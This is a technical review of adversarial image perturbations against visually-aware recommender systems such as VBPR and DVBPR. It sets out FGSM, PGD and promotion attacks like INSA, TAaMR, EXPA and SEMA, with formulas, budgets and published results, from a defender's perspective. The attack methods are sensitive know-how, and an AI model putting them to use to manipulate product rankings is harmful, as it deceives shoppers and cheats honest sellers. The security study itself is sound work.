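# Altered product images that attack visually-aware recommender systems, and defences that reconstruct or detect them

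## How product images enter a recommendation score

A recommender system ranks a catalogue of items for each user, so that a shop with millions of products can show a shopper the few dozen she is most likely to want. Classic systems learn only from behaviour, on the assumption that people who bought the same things in the past will probably make similar choices again. Since the mid-2010s researchers have also used item images, because appearance matters a lot when people choose things like clothing or holiday lets. A *visually-aware recommender* scores an item for a user based partly on features of the item's image. A neural network called the *feature extractor* turns the image into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, which the rest of the system uses.

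Sellers usually supply the product photographs, and they profit when their items rank high. A seller can alter an image too slightly for shoppers to notice and still change the item's recommendation score. Whether this benefits the seller depends on how the system calculates rank from the image's pixels.

### Learning a ranking from purchases

Most shops have few ratings but long logs of clicks, views and purchases. These logs are *implicit feedback*, because users never state an opinion. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) points out that such logs contain only positive observations. A user who never bought an item may dislike it, or may buy it later. If a model is trained to score every missing user-item pair 0, it learns to give 0 to the same items it must later rank, and a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly cannot rank them at all.

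Their alternative, Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), trains on comparisons. Each training example is a triple (u, i, j): a user u, an item i that she interacted with and an item j that she did not. The model computes a score s for each of the two items, and training minimises

L = −Σ ln σ(s(u,i) − s(u,j)) + λ‖Θ‖²

The sum runs over the triples. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score difference into the probability that u prefers i to j. Θ is the set of learned parameters, and λ sets the penalty on large ones. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the triple adds 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen item leads by 2, the triple adds 0.13; if it trails by 2, it adds 2.13. The amount added depends only on the difference between the two scores. A large shop has far too many triples to go through, so training samples them at random.

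BPR does not specify how the model computes s. The usual choice is matrix factorisation, which learns a vector γ_u for each user and a vector γ_i for each item, and takes their inner product γ_u·γ_i. One can think of γ_u as the user's tastes and γ_i as the item's properties, though nobody decides in advance what each dimension means.

### VBPR and DVBPR

He and McAuley (2015), in *VBPR*, added the picture. Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking keeps the BPR loss and extends the score:

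s(u,i) = α + β_u + β_i + γ_u·γ_i + θ_u·(E f_i) + β′·f_i

Here α is a constant, and β_u and β_i are offsets for the user and the item. The vector f_i holds 4,096 image features from a network already trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The learned matrix E compresses these features to about twenty dimensions. θ_u represents the user's visual taste in that smaller space, and β′ represents users' overall opinion of an item's appearance.

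Work on attacks mostly needs less than this. Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, gave each user a single vector and dropped the offsets:

s(u,i) = γ_u·(γ_i + E f_i)

- γ_u is the learned vector of user u.
- γ_i is the learned vector of item i, which comes from interactions.
- f_i = f(x_i) is the output of the feature extractor f for the item's image x_i.
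- E is the learned matrix that maps image features into the space of γ_u and γ_i.

Tang and colleagues compared using one user vector with using two and found no significant difference. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score with features from ResNet50, an image-classification network.

Training adjusts γ_u, γ_i and E but keeps the extractor fixed. According to Tang and colleagues, training the extractor too would risk overfitting, because interaction data are sparse and the extractor has a great many parameters. They add that each update would have to run through the whole deep network. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021) describes a fixed extractor followed by a learned E as the field's common architecture. This design is less secure because anyone, including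 a seller, can download the extractor.

*Visually-Aware Fashion Recommendation and Design with Generative Image Models* (Kang, Fang and colleagues, 2017) introduces DVBPR, a "deep" variant of VBPR. It replaces the fixed extractor with an eight-layer image network Φ, trained from raw pixels jointly with the recommender, and scores an item by s(u,i) = θ_u·Φ(x_i). On the paper's Amazon Fashion data, DVBPR reached an AUC of 0.796, against 0.748 for VBPR. AUC is the share of pairs of a chosen and an unchosen item that the model puts in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. DVBPR also omits the item offset and the non-visual item vector, because results improved without them. This omission matters more to a defender than the accuracy does, because everything that distinguishes one item from another now passes through the image, whereas an established item under VBPR also has a term, γ_u·γ_i,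 that no photograph can alter. However, a seller cannot download Φ, because it is trained as part of the recommender.

### Two-stage ranking and cold start

A large platform has too many items to run an elaborate model on every one at each visit. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the typical pipeline, in which candidate generation (retrieval) picks a small subset out of as many as billions of items, a ranking stage scores that subset with heavier models, and a re-ranking stage adjusts the result for aims such as diversity and revenue. *OneMall* (2026), on the shopping service of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, explains why the ranking model predicts much better than the retrieval model. The retrieval model can use only separate features of the user and the item, while the ranking model also gets features that combine the two, such as the user's past clicks on items with the same tag.

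The ranker can only show items that the candidate generator has selected, which *CASP* (2026) treats as a structural property of these systems. An altered picture that fools the ranker therefore does not help a seller whose item never reaches it. Platforms add some new items to the candidates so that those items can start to collect interactions, and the experiments in *Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) are based on this practice. BPR, which has no access to images, selects 1,000 candidates for each user. One ordinary test item and one new item are added, the new item with either its original or its altered picture, and a visually-aware model ranks all 1,002. The new item is hard to rank highly because the 1,000 candidates already suit the user.

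A *cold-start item* is a new item with no interactions. Training has no purchases from which to learn its γ_i, so its score reduces to γ_u·E f_i, and adding images helps these items most. He and McAuley used a looser definition, counting an item as cold if it had fewer than five interactions in the training data. On men's clothing from Amazon, plain BPR with matrix factorisation had an AUC of 0.55 on cold items, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while VBPR reached 0.69. On Tradesy.com, a second-hand marketplace where most things sell once, the figures were 0.52 and 0.76. Cold items made up around 60% of the test set for Amazon clothing and 80% for Tradesy, so an operator cannot simply switch off the image term for them.

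Cold start also suits attackers. Liu and Larson point out that a platform can block tampering with established items by forbidding sellers to change a picture once the item has begun to collect interactions. This rule does not stop a seller from uploading an altered picture when first listing the item.

### Pictures from sellers, and profiles from fake users

Few platforms with millions of items can keep out altered images by photographing everything themselves. Cohen and colleagues say it is common practice to let item providers upload the images. Amazon's sellers upload product photos, and YouTube's creators upload thumbnails.

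Most research on manipulating recommenders is about *shilling*, or profile injection, in which the attacker registers fake users and gives them histories that look genuine but favour the item being promoted. These histories enter the training data, so the next training run produces different vectors, possibly for many users and items. An image attack instead alters only the item's picture, without needing fake users or changing any learned parameters. It takes effect as soon as the platform has extracted features from the new file.

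The two attacks therefore need different defences. According to Yin and colleagues' summary, detectors of fake profiles rely on the assumption that malicious and genuine users interact with items in different patterns. A doctored photograph leaves no such pattern in the logs, so even good shilling detection gives an operator no protection against it. Both attacks can serve the same purpose, and Cohen and colleagues note that shilling can also be highly effective for cold items.

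### What a changed picture does to the scores

Let x be the honest image of item i and x* the altered one. Write out the simplified VBPR score for each and subtract. The term γ_u·γ_i appears in both and cancels, which leaves

Δs(u,i) = γ_u·E(f(x*) − f(x))

Pushing one item does not change the score of any other item j, as Cohen and colleagues observe, because that score contains γ_u, γ_j, E and f_j, and the attack alters none of them. Other items still drop in the ranking when the pushed item overtakes them. Their scores also stay the same only until the next training run, when the altered features become part of the training data.

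For example, suppose the features have three dimensions and the learned space has two. Let γ_u = (2, 1), and let E have rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). Items A, B and C are established. Item D is new, so its γ_i is zero.

| Item | γ_i | Image features f_i | γ_u·γ_i | γ_u·E f_i | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| B | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
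| C | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| D, honest image | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| D, altered image | (0, 0) | (0.7, 0.6, 0.3) | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

D ranks last of the four items with its original image, although its visual term equals the highest among A, B and C. Altering the image changes D's features by (0.4, 0.1, 0.1). E maps this change to (0.5, 0), and the inner product with γ_u adds 1.0 to D's score. D moves up to second place, while the scores of A, B and C stay the same.

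For a second user with the vector (−1, 1), the same shift of (0.5, 0) changes D's score by −0.5, so the altered picture hurts the seller. All users see the same image, so an attacker who wants broad exposure must look for a direction that raises the score on balance across users. The full VBPR formula makes this search easier because its term β′·f_i contains no user vector, so whatever a new picture adds to that term is the same for every user.

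Tang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a tiny change in pixels can cause a large change in score. The extractor may turn it into a large change in features, or the features may change only slightly while the recommender responds strongly to that change. They think both occur. A defence that fixes only the recommender leaves the extractor as vulnerable as before.

### Perturbations, budgets and the two standard attacks

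The difference between the altered and the clean image, x* − x, is the *perturbation*. Its *budget* ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files. With ε = 4, a value of 120 may end anywhere from 116 to 124. Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, and multiplying their budgets by 255 makes them comparable.

Such small changes suffice because their effects add up across many pixel values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain this with a linear model that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by ε·m·n. The effect grows with n while the change to each value stays at ε, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels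 has 150,528 values. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Random noise of equal size mostly cancels itself out. Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2020), in *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems*, cite an experiment on BPR that shows a similar difference when the changes are made to a recommender's learned vectors instead of to pixels. Adversarial changes cut a standard measure of ranking quality by 21.2%, and random ones cut it by 1.6%.

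The *Fast Gradient Sign Method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, puts this into one line:

x* = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

J is whatever the attacker wants to increase, and the gradient ∇ₓJ holds, for each pixel value, the rate at which J rises with it. FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε. *Projected Gradient Descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh before each:

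xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ)))

After each step, the projection Π resets any pixel more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 4 and α = 1, a pixel that starts at 120 may rise to 121 and then 122, and fall again if the gradient changes sign, but it cannot exceed 124. In practice, an attacker must also keep values between 0 and 255 and round them to whole numbers, or the image file will not preserve the perturbation.

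PGD is the stronger of the two. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around single test images and found that the runs ended at very similar values of J. They conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, not recommenders. PGD has become the usual test for defences in general, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

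To compute ∇ₓJ exactly, an attacker needs the parameters of both the recommender and the extractor. An attack with that access is *white-box*, and one without access to the recommender's parameters is *black-box*. A black-box attacker may still have the extractor. In the attack of Cohen and colleagues, for example, the attacker does not know γ_u or E but can download the extractor, which is public, and gets the missing part of the gradient by submitting images and observing the scores.

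The choice of J depends on the attacker's aim. In a *promotion attack*, J is the score of one chosen item, for one user or summed over many, and the attacker is typically the item's seller. In an *untargeted attack*, J is the recommender's own loss, and the attack makes recommendations worse in general. Tang and colleagues demonstrate an untargeted attack on VBPR with images from Pinterest. Given one picture that a user had saved and three that she had not, the model correctly ranked the saved picture first. After FGSM with a budget of one or two steps out of 255, the saved picture no longer came first. It is hard to say who besides a saboteur would benefit from an untargeted attack, but such attacks are convenient for experiments, and some defence papers test only against them.

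### The datasets

Most of the studies rest on a few collections of fashion items. The Amazon sets consist of customer reviews, which researchers treat as implicit feedback whatever the review says. Each item has one image. Kang and colleagues give these sizes, after dropping users with fewer than five interactions:

| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | 34,244 | 110,636 | 254,870 |
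| Amazon Women | 97,678 | 347,591 | 827,678 |
| Amazon Fashion (tops, bottoms and shoes) | 64,583 | 234,892 | 513,367 |
| Tradesy.com | 33,864 | 326,393 | 655,409 |

Liu and Larson use the Amazon Men and Tradesy datasets, and Yin and colleagues use Amazon Men and Amazon Fashion. Datasets with the same name can differ. For example, He and McAuley's version of Amazon Men has about 10,000 fewer items.

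All four datasets have only two or three interactions per item, so γ_i is learned from little data and the score depends heavily on the image. They also cover goods that people choose by appearance. In He and McAuley's tests, VBPR improved AUC over plain BPR by 10.4% on men's clothing but only 1.7% on mobile phones and accessories. Images probably affect the score less on a platform that has dense click logs or sells products whose looks matter less. Its operator would want to measure that effect before relying on published figures for attack damage.

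## Attacks computed with full access to the recommender

An operator can measure that effect most directly by attacking its own system with everything it holds: the user vectors, the matrix E, the extractor's weights and the purchase logs. Few sellers will ever know this much, but the result shows how far altered pictures could move items if all of this information leaked. A defender should reproduce it before trying weaker attacks.

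Full access makes the gradient exact. For the simplified VBPR score, the chain rule gives

∇ₓs(u,i) = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ Eᵀγ_u

The vector Eᵀγ_u has one entry per image feature and points in the direction in feature space that raises user u's score fastest. The matrix ∂f/∂x gives the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel value. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, multiplies Eᵀγ_u by this matrix in a single backward pass through the extractor, without computing the full matrix.

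The attacks below have three aims: to spoil recommendations in general, to make the extractor mistake an item for one from a popular category, and to raise an item's score directly. A dishonest seller usually gains most from the last.

### Why four grey levels can be enough

A hypothetical example illustrates the adding-up effect that Goodfellow and colleagues described. Suppose an image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and changing any one of them by one grey level changes a user's score by 0.00001. If the attacker moves every value by 4 levels in the direction that raises the score, the linearised score rises by 150,528 × 4 × 0.00001, or about 6.0. If the directions are random, the total change has a standard deviation of 4 × 0.00001 × √150,528, or about 0.016. The aligned change is about 388 times that standard deviation, even though every value moves by 4 levels in both cases.

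Attacks on real models shift scores by a similar order of magnitude. In Merra (2021), *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, a single sign step with a budget of 4 against VBPR trained on Amazon Men raised the attacked items' scores by 2.24 on average. If the score were linear over that range, the average gradient would be about 0.0000037 per grey level, roughly a third of the illustrative value.

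The linear estimate gets worse as the picture moves away from the original, which is why attacks with several steps, such as PGD, do better. In Merra's tests on a small set of children's clothing, the average shift from INSA, an attack described below, grew from about 1 to more than 3 as the budget rose from 4 to 16 and the number of steps from one to eight. Several small steps can also change the picture less visibly than one large step. On Amazon Women, at a budget of 8, Merra measured LPIPS scores of 0.029 for FGSM and 0.011 for PGD. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, so a lower score means a less visible change.

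### Raising the ranking loss

An untargeted attack can reuse the recommender's training loss. For a triple (u, i, j), let d be the score of the liked item i minus the score of the other item j. The BPR loss is −ln σ(d), and its derivative with respect to d is −σ(−d), which is always negative, so the attacker raises the loss by reducing d. Following the gradient changes the liked item's picture to lower its score and the other item's picture to raise its score. Yin and colleagues alter both pictures this way.

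When the model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, σ(−d) is tiny (0.007 at d = 5), so an attack that followed the raw gradient would barely change the image. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so for a single triple the step is the same size whatever the margin.

Yin and colleagues settled on a budget of 16 as a compromise between damage and visibility. Their test ranks each user's held-out item against 100 random items that she never interacted with. On Amazon Men, VBPR's hit ratios fell as follows:

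| Images | HR@5 | HR@20 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.312 | 0.556 |
| FGSM | 0.010 | 0.234 |
| PGD | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Random order, for comparison | 0.050 | 0.198 |

The values in the last row are 5 and 20 divided by 101. The recommender does far worse under PGD than shuffling would, so the attack has put the liked items at the bottom of the ranking rather than only erasing the information in the pictures. The damage was small at a budget of 8.

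Yin and colleagues also report results for DVBPR, but these should not count as a second confirmation. Apart from rounding, each DVBPR figure is about 1.112 times the matching VBPR figure, on both datasets and under every attack. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio.

A seller could not easily mount this attack, because it requires control over the pictures of many items, including competitors'. An intruder in the platform's image store could do it. For most operators, it serves as a stress test and a way to compare their system with published defences.

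### Making the extractor see a popular category

Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020), in *TAaMR*, used the attack for a commercial purpose, to promote a category that the system seldom recommends, such as socks. They altered the category's pictures until the extractor classified them as something the system recommends often, such as running shoes. They assumed that pictures classified as running shoes would also rank like running shoes.

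The code that Di Noia and colleagues published follows these steps:

1. Classify every catalogue image with the extractor and store its features.
2. Produce recommendations and count how often each category appears in them.
3. Choose a rarely recommended category to attack and a popular one to imitate.
4. Alter the pictures with FGSM or PGD so that the classifier assigns them to the popular category.
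5. Extract features again, produce new recommendations and compare.

With L as the classifier's loss for the popular category p, the PGD version repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, p)))

The minus sign makes the attack lower the loss for category p. The formula contains neither E nor any user vector, so the attack needs full access to the extractor but not to the recommender. Merra therefore classifies it as black-box. Liu and Larson classify it as an insider attack, because only the platform has the interaction data needed to find the most popular category. However, a seller could probably guess a popular category from public bestseller lists.

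Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders*, tested the assumption behind TAaMR. On Amazon Men they altered pictures of sandals to look like running shoes, which the system recommended over four times as often. Besides FGSM and PGD they used the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that switches the class. These are their results for VBPR with an ordinary ResNet50:

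| Attack | Budget | Attack success rate | Change in features (mean squared, × 1,000) | Sandals per top-20 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.64 |
| FGSM | 4 | 65% | 14.1 | 0.57 |
| FGSM | 8 | 87% | 36.3 | 0.61 |
| Carlini and Wagner | not fixed | 89% | 20.5 | 0.60 |
| PGD | 4 | 97% | 36.9 | 1.09 |
| PGD | 8 | 100% | 135.0 | 1.57 |

The Carlini and Wagner attack fooled the classifier nine times in ten, but users saw slightly fewer sandals than before. Anelli and colleagues conclude that the success rate against the classifier does not predict the effect on recommendations, and that the size of the change in features is a better predictor. Size does not fully explain the effect, though, because FGSM at a budget of 8 and PGD at a budget of 4 changed the features by almost the same amount, and only PGD made sandals more common.

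Anelli and colleagues retrained each recommender on the altered pictures, so γ_u, γ_i and E changed too. Small differences in these figures, such as 0.57 against 0.64, may reflect the new training run as much as the attack.

### Why fooling a classifier need not move a ranking

The classifier and the recommender use the same features but weight them differently. The classifier's last layer gives each category c the value w_c·f + b_c and predicts the category with the highest value. To make it label a sandal as a running shoe, an attack must change the features by some Δf for which (w_shoe − w_sandal)·Δf exceeds the sandal category's current lead. The same Δf changes user u's score by (Eᵀγ_u)·Δf. The classifier's weights come from training on ImageNet labels and the recommender's from training on purchases, and neither training process aligns the two.

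The four-item example from the previous section shows that changing the classifier's output and raising a user's score can take different changes to an item's features. In that example, Eᵀγ_u equals (2, 1, 1). Suppose that w_shoe − w_sandal is (−1, 2, 0). Changing item D's features by (−0.2, 0.4, 0) raises the classifier's score for "running shoe" relative to "sandal" by 1.0 but leaves the user's score for D unchanged. The change that lifted D to second place, (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), lowers that relative classifier score by 0.2.

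Even a perfect imitation would give the sandal only part of the running shoes' advantage, because an established running shoe also owes its rank to γ_u·γ_i, which no image can copy. An attack on a classifier succeeds once the image crosses the boundary between two categories, whereas an attack on a ranking has to move the item above particular competitors, and further movement in the right direction keeps helping.

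DVBPR presents attackers with another obstacle because it does not use the public network. When Merra tested it with pictures computed against ResNet50, the attacked category appeared less often in recommendations on Amazon Men under all three attacks. On Amazon Women, however, the Carlini and Wagner attack raised the category's average from 0.78 to 0.90 items per top-20 list, so a private extractor does not reliably stop such attacks.

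### Raising the score for every user

Liu and Larson dropped the classifier and attacked the ranking score itself. Their insider attack, INSA, looks for a perturbation δ that raises one item's score summed over all users. For VBPR it maximises

Σ_u θ_u·(E f(x + δ))

where θ_u is the user's visual taste vector from the full VBPR formula. Since the expression is linear in θ_u, the sum equals the number of users times the score for a single imaginary user whose θ is the average of everyone's. INSA on VBPR is thus an attack on the average taste, and it gives no extra weight to users for whom the item is already close to the top.

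The version for DVBPR instead maximises Σ_u exp(θ_u·Φ(x + δ)). Because of the exponential, a user whose score is 3 counts about 20 times as much as one whose score is 0. This concentrates the attack on users whose scores are already high, which suits a seller who wants places in the top five more than a higher average score. Liu and Larson also attacked AlexRank, a simple recommender that ranks items higher if their pictures resemble those of the user's past purchases.

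Liu and Larson randomly chose 1,000 items per dataset and kept them out of training so that they were cold. The recommender ranked each one in the lists of 1,002 items described in the previous section. After optimising a picture, the attack clipped the changes to the budget and rounded the pixels to 8-bit values. With a budget of 32, the average HR@5 on Amazon Men rose from 0.0017 to 0.268 for VBPR and from 0.0010 to 0.721 for DVBPR. For VBPR, the average number of users with an altered item in their top five rose from about 60 to about 9,200. The altered item appeared there 14 times as often as the item the user had actually chosen, which had an HR@5 of 0.019.

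The attack did little harm to other merchants. The HR@5 of ordinary test items fell from 0.0191 to 0.0190 under VBPR and from 0.0195 to 0.0170 under DVBPR. However, Liu and Larson attacked only one item at a time, and many sellers attacking at once would compete for the same five places.

A budget of 32 leaves visible traces. Liu and Larson justify it by arguing that a large platform cannot inspect every picture by hand, but they also repeated the attack with smaller budgets on 100 of the items. The average HR@5 was:

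| Recommender and dataset | Original | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexRank, Amazon Men | 0.002 | 0.786 | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.830 |
| AlexRank, Tradesy | 0.005 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.938 | 0.940 |
| VBPR, Amazon Men | 0.002 | 0.293 | 0.316 | 0.350 | 0.360 |
| VBPR, Tradesy | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| DVBPR, Amazon Men | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.371 | 0.704 |
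| DVBPR, Tradesy | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.112 | 0.273 |

For the two recommenders with a pre-trained extractor, a budget of 4 has most of the effect of a budget of 32. DVBPR, by contrast, resists small changes but is vulnerable to larger ones. Liu and Larson do not explain the difference. For an operator with a public extractor, the ε = 4 column shows the realistic risk, since nobody is likely to spot a change that small.

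Against VBPR on Tradesy, the attack on all 1,000 items at a budget of 32 lowered their average score by 0.79, even though it was designed to raise the summed score. HR@5 still rose from 0.002 to 0.078. Evidently the altered pictures raised scores a lot for some users and lowered them for many more. The optimiser also worked poorly, so the Tradesy figures for VBPR may understate what a better-tuned attack would achieve.

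Liu and Larson also found that recommenders with shorter learned vectors were more vulnerable, so an operator who shortens the vectors to save storage may make attacks easier.

### Raising the score for one user

The white-box attack of Cohen and colleagues picks one item and one user and repeats a simple step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + sign(∇ₓs(u,i))

Each step changes a pixel value by at most one grey level, and larger steps worked less well. There is no projection, so after 20 steps a value may have changed by up to 20 levels. This makes the attack comparable to the larger budgets above, not to ε = 4. Cohen and colleagues chose the limit of 20 steps by looking at the pictures. Beyond 20 steps, noise began to show, mostly on the plain white backgrounds typical of product photographs. They also measured SSIM, an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, which averaged 0.965 after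 10 steps, 0.942 after 20 and 0.914 after 30.

The experiments covered 100 random user-item pairs from each of two Amazon datasets, Clothing with 455,412 items and Electronics with 224,852. A random item almost never appears in a user's top 20 in catalogues this large. The experiments included attacks on VBPR and on DeepStyle, a related model that also uses item categories.

| Dataset | Recommender | HR@1 | HR@10 | HR@20 |
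|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | VBPR | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Clothing | DeepStyle | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Electronics | VBPR | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Electronics | DeepStyle | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

These hit ratios are much higher than INSA's for VBPR, but each picture here has to work for only one user, which is easier than finding a single picture that works for everyone, as INSA does.

### A small visual gain is no protection

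The attack can succeed even where images add little to the recommender's accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured how much images help by comparing VBPR with plain BPR. Images raised AUC from 0.64 to 0.79 (23%) in Clothing, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 (2%) in Electronics. The attack still put a random electronic product into the target user's top 20 in 60% of cases.

An image term that adds little to AUC can still let an attacker change scores a lot. The gain in AUC depends on how much unaltered pictures improve predictions beyond what purchase data already provide, which is little in Electronics because purchases alone predict well there. The attack's effect depends on how steeply the score responds to image features and how far the attacker can push them. Training gives E some weight on the pictures even when they add little, and an attacker can search for a combination of features that unaltered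 photographs rarely produce.

Electronics may be a typical case. *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?* (2025) examines 14 recommenders that use images and text, and replaces those features with constants or random noise to measure their contribution. Models that combine the features simply, such as VBPR, gained only a little accuracy from them. An operator could run the same test. If accuracy drops only slightly and the shop has few cold items, removing the image term may be the simplest defence.

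### Comparing the promotion attacks

Liu and Larson ran TAaMR in their own set-up, with AlexNet as the classifier and "jersey, T-shirt" as the popular category for Amazon Men. Under VBPR, TAaMR raised the HR@5 of cold items by 0.0014 with FGSM and lowered it by 0.0011 with PGD, whereas INSA had raised it by 0.266.

Merra compared all three promotion attacks under equal conditions, with one step and a budget of 4. The average changes in the predicted VBPR score were:

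| Dataset | TAaMR | INSA | Sign attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Boys & Girls | −0.14 | 0.83 | 1.85 |
| Amazon Men | −0.11 | 2.22 | 2.24 |
| Pinterest | 0.48 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

The attacks on the score beat TAaMR in every other comparison, but the results for the top-50 lists are mixed. On Amazon Men, attacked items appeared in these lists 187% more often under INSA and 169% more often under the sign attack, but 16% less often under TAaMR. On Pinterest, the order reversed, with TAaMR increasing their appearances by 83%, INSA by 21% and the sign attack by 5%. With only about 20 attacked items per dataset, a few items near the edge of the top 50 could cause such a reversal. Even so, the Pinterest result is a good reason to include TAaMR in tests.

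### What full access means in practice

Someone with white-box access is an employee, an intruder who has copied the model, or the operator's own test team. Liu and Larson call their insider scenario "not particularly realistic", and Cohen and colleagues say much the same of theirs. Against VBPR, however, the only secret INSA needs is one vector, Eᵀ times the average of θ_u, because the attack reduces to an attack on the average user. With ResNet50 features, that vector has 2,048 numbers. Anyone who obtained it could use the public extractor to compute the attack for any new product without customer records, at least until retraining changed the vector. Black-box attacks try to estimate the direction of such a vector without access to the model's parameters.

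Both teams describe white-box results as an upper bound, but the measured results are not a strict ceiling. An attacker who knows less chooses from the same set of permitted pictures, so he cannot do better than the best picture in that set. A white-box attack may not find that picture either, because it takes a limited number of steps towards an objective that only approximates what the seller wants. In Electronics, one of Cohen and colleagues' black-box variants reached an HR@1 of 0.47 against VBPR, compared with 0.45 for the white-box attack, though with 100 pairs this gap is well within chance.

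A defender should therefore run the attack for more steps than the published versions did, and try both the plain sum and an objective like DVBPR's exponential, which favours users within reach. The defender should also put the altered picture through the platform's real upload process before scoring it. Anelli and colleagues saved their pictures in a lossless format because JPEG compression can weaken a perturbation, so a shop that converts every upload to JPEG needs to know what survives. Computing time is no obstacle, since Liu and Larson produced 1,000 altered pictures in about two hours on one consumer graphics card from 2018.

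## Attacks by sellers who see only part of the system

An ordinary seller has neither the user vectors nor the matrix E, but can learn from bestseller lists and advertising which products are popular. A seller with some technical skill can also download the public networks that platforms commonly use as feature extractors. A patient seller can open shopper accounts, upload different pictures of a product and see how its rank changes. Some may collect part of the purchase data, since many shops publish customers' reviews. The attacks below begin with knowledge of the market alone, then add platform feedback, the extractor and purchase histories.

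### Borrowing the look of a bestseller

Liu and Larson built two attacks around a *hook item*, a product that already sells well. The seller gives a new item features like the hook's, hoping the recommender will rank the new item well too.

The semantic attack, SEMA, requires only a hook. The seller changes what the picture shows. Liu and Larson tested a version called c-SEMA, in which they pasted a small picture of the hook beside the product and added a caption such as "match your jeans". The hooks were Levi's 501 jeans on Amazon Men and a grey coat on Tradesy, the items with the most interactions in each dataset. A more careful seller could photograph a model wearing both the jeans and the shoes being sold. Liu and Larson made one example of this "natural" version but did not measure its effect, because producing 1,000 such pictures would have taken too long.

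The expert attack, EXPA, also requires the extractor. It leaves the content of the picture alone and looks for a perturbation δ, within the budget, that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − f(x_hook)‖²

No user vector appears in this formula. Liu and Larson ran 5,000 optimisation steps per picture with a budget of 32. They ranked the same 1,000 cold items as for INSA, their attack with full access, again in lists of 1,002. The average HR@5 was:

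| Recommender and dataset | Original | c-SEMA | EXPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexRank, Amazon Men | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0036 |
| VBPR, Amazon Men | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.0150 |
| DVBPR, Amazon Men | 0.0010 | 0.0181 | 0.0646 |
| AlexRank, Tradesy | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 |
| VBPR, Tradesy | 0.0022 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| DVBPR, Tradesy | 0.0011 | 0.0005 | 0.0384 |

These numbers are small next to INSA's 0.268 for VBPR on Amazon Men, but on a large platform even a small effect can reach many users. Liu and Larson calculate that c-SEMA's result for DVBPR on Amazon Men corresponds to places in the top-five lists of 582 users. EXPA's results for DVBPR overstate the threat from sellers, because the attack appears to use DVBPR's own image network, which a seller cannot download. The pasted inset may be the more realistic threat when the extractor is private.

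### Why a hook can fail

The gain from each attack has an upper limit. Even if EXPA succeeds completely, the new item gains only the visual part of the hook's score, γ_u·E f(x_hook), not the part that comes from the hook's sales.

The four-item example from the first section shows how this can backfire. Item A ranks first with a score of 2.4, but half of that score comes from past purchases. If a seller used A as the hook for the new item D, D would score 1.2 with A's features, less than the 1.3 it gets from its own unaltered picture.

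Liu and Larson saw a similar result on Tradesy when they repeated EXPA with smaller budgets on 100 of the items. Under AlexRank, which ranks purely by visual similarity, the average HR@5 fell from 0.0054 to 0.0020 at a budget of 4 and to zero at a budget of 8 or more. The pictures ranked worse as they came closer to the grey coat. Liu and Larson note that the coat had a low hit ratio, despite being the most popular item in the data.

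EXPA had little effect at small budgets when the extractor was public. Under VBPR on Amazon Men, HR@5 on the 100 items fell from 0.0018 to 0.0008 at a budget of 4, and rose to 0.0075 at 8 and 0.0167 at 32. INSA had reached 0.293 on the same items at a budget of 4. Attackers had access to the extractor in both cases, so INSA's nearly invisible changes were so effective because its attacker also knew users' tastes. Keeping user vectors secret therefore gives a platform real protection against this kind of attack, at least until someone finds another way to estimate the vectors.

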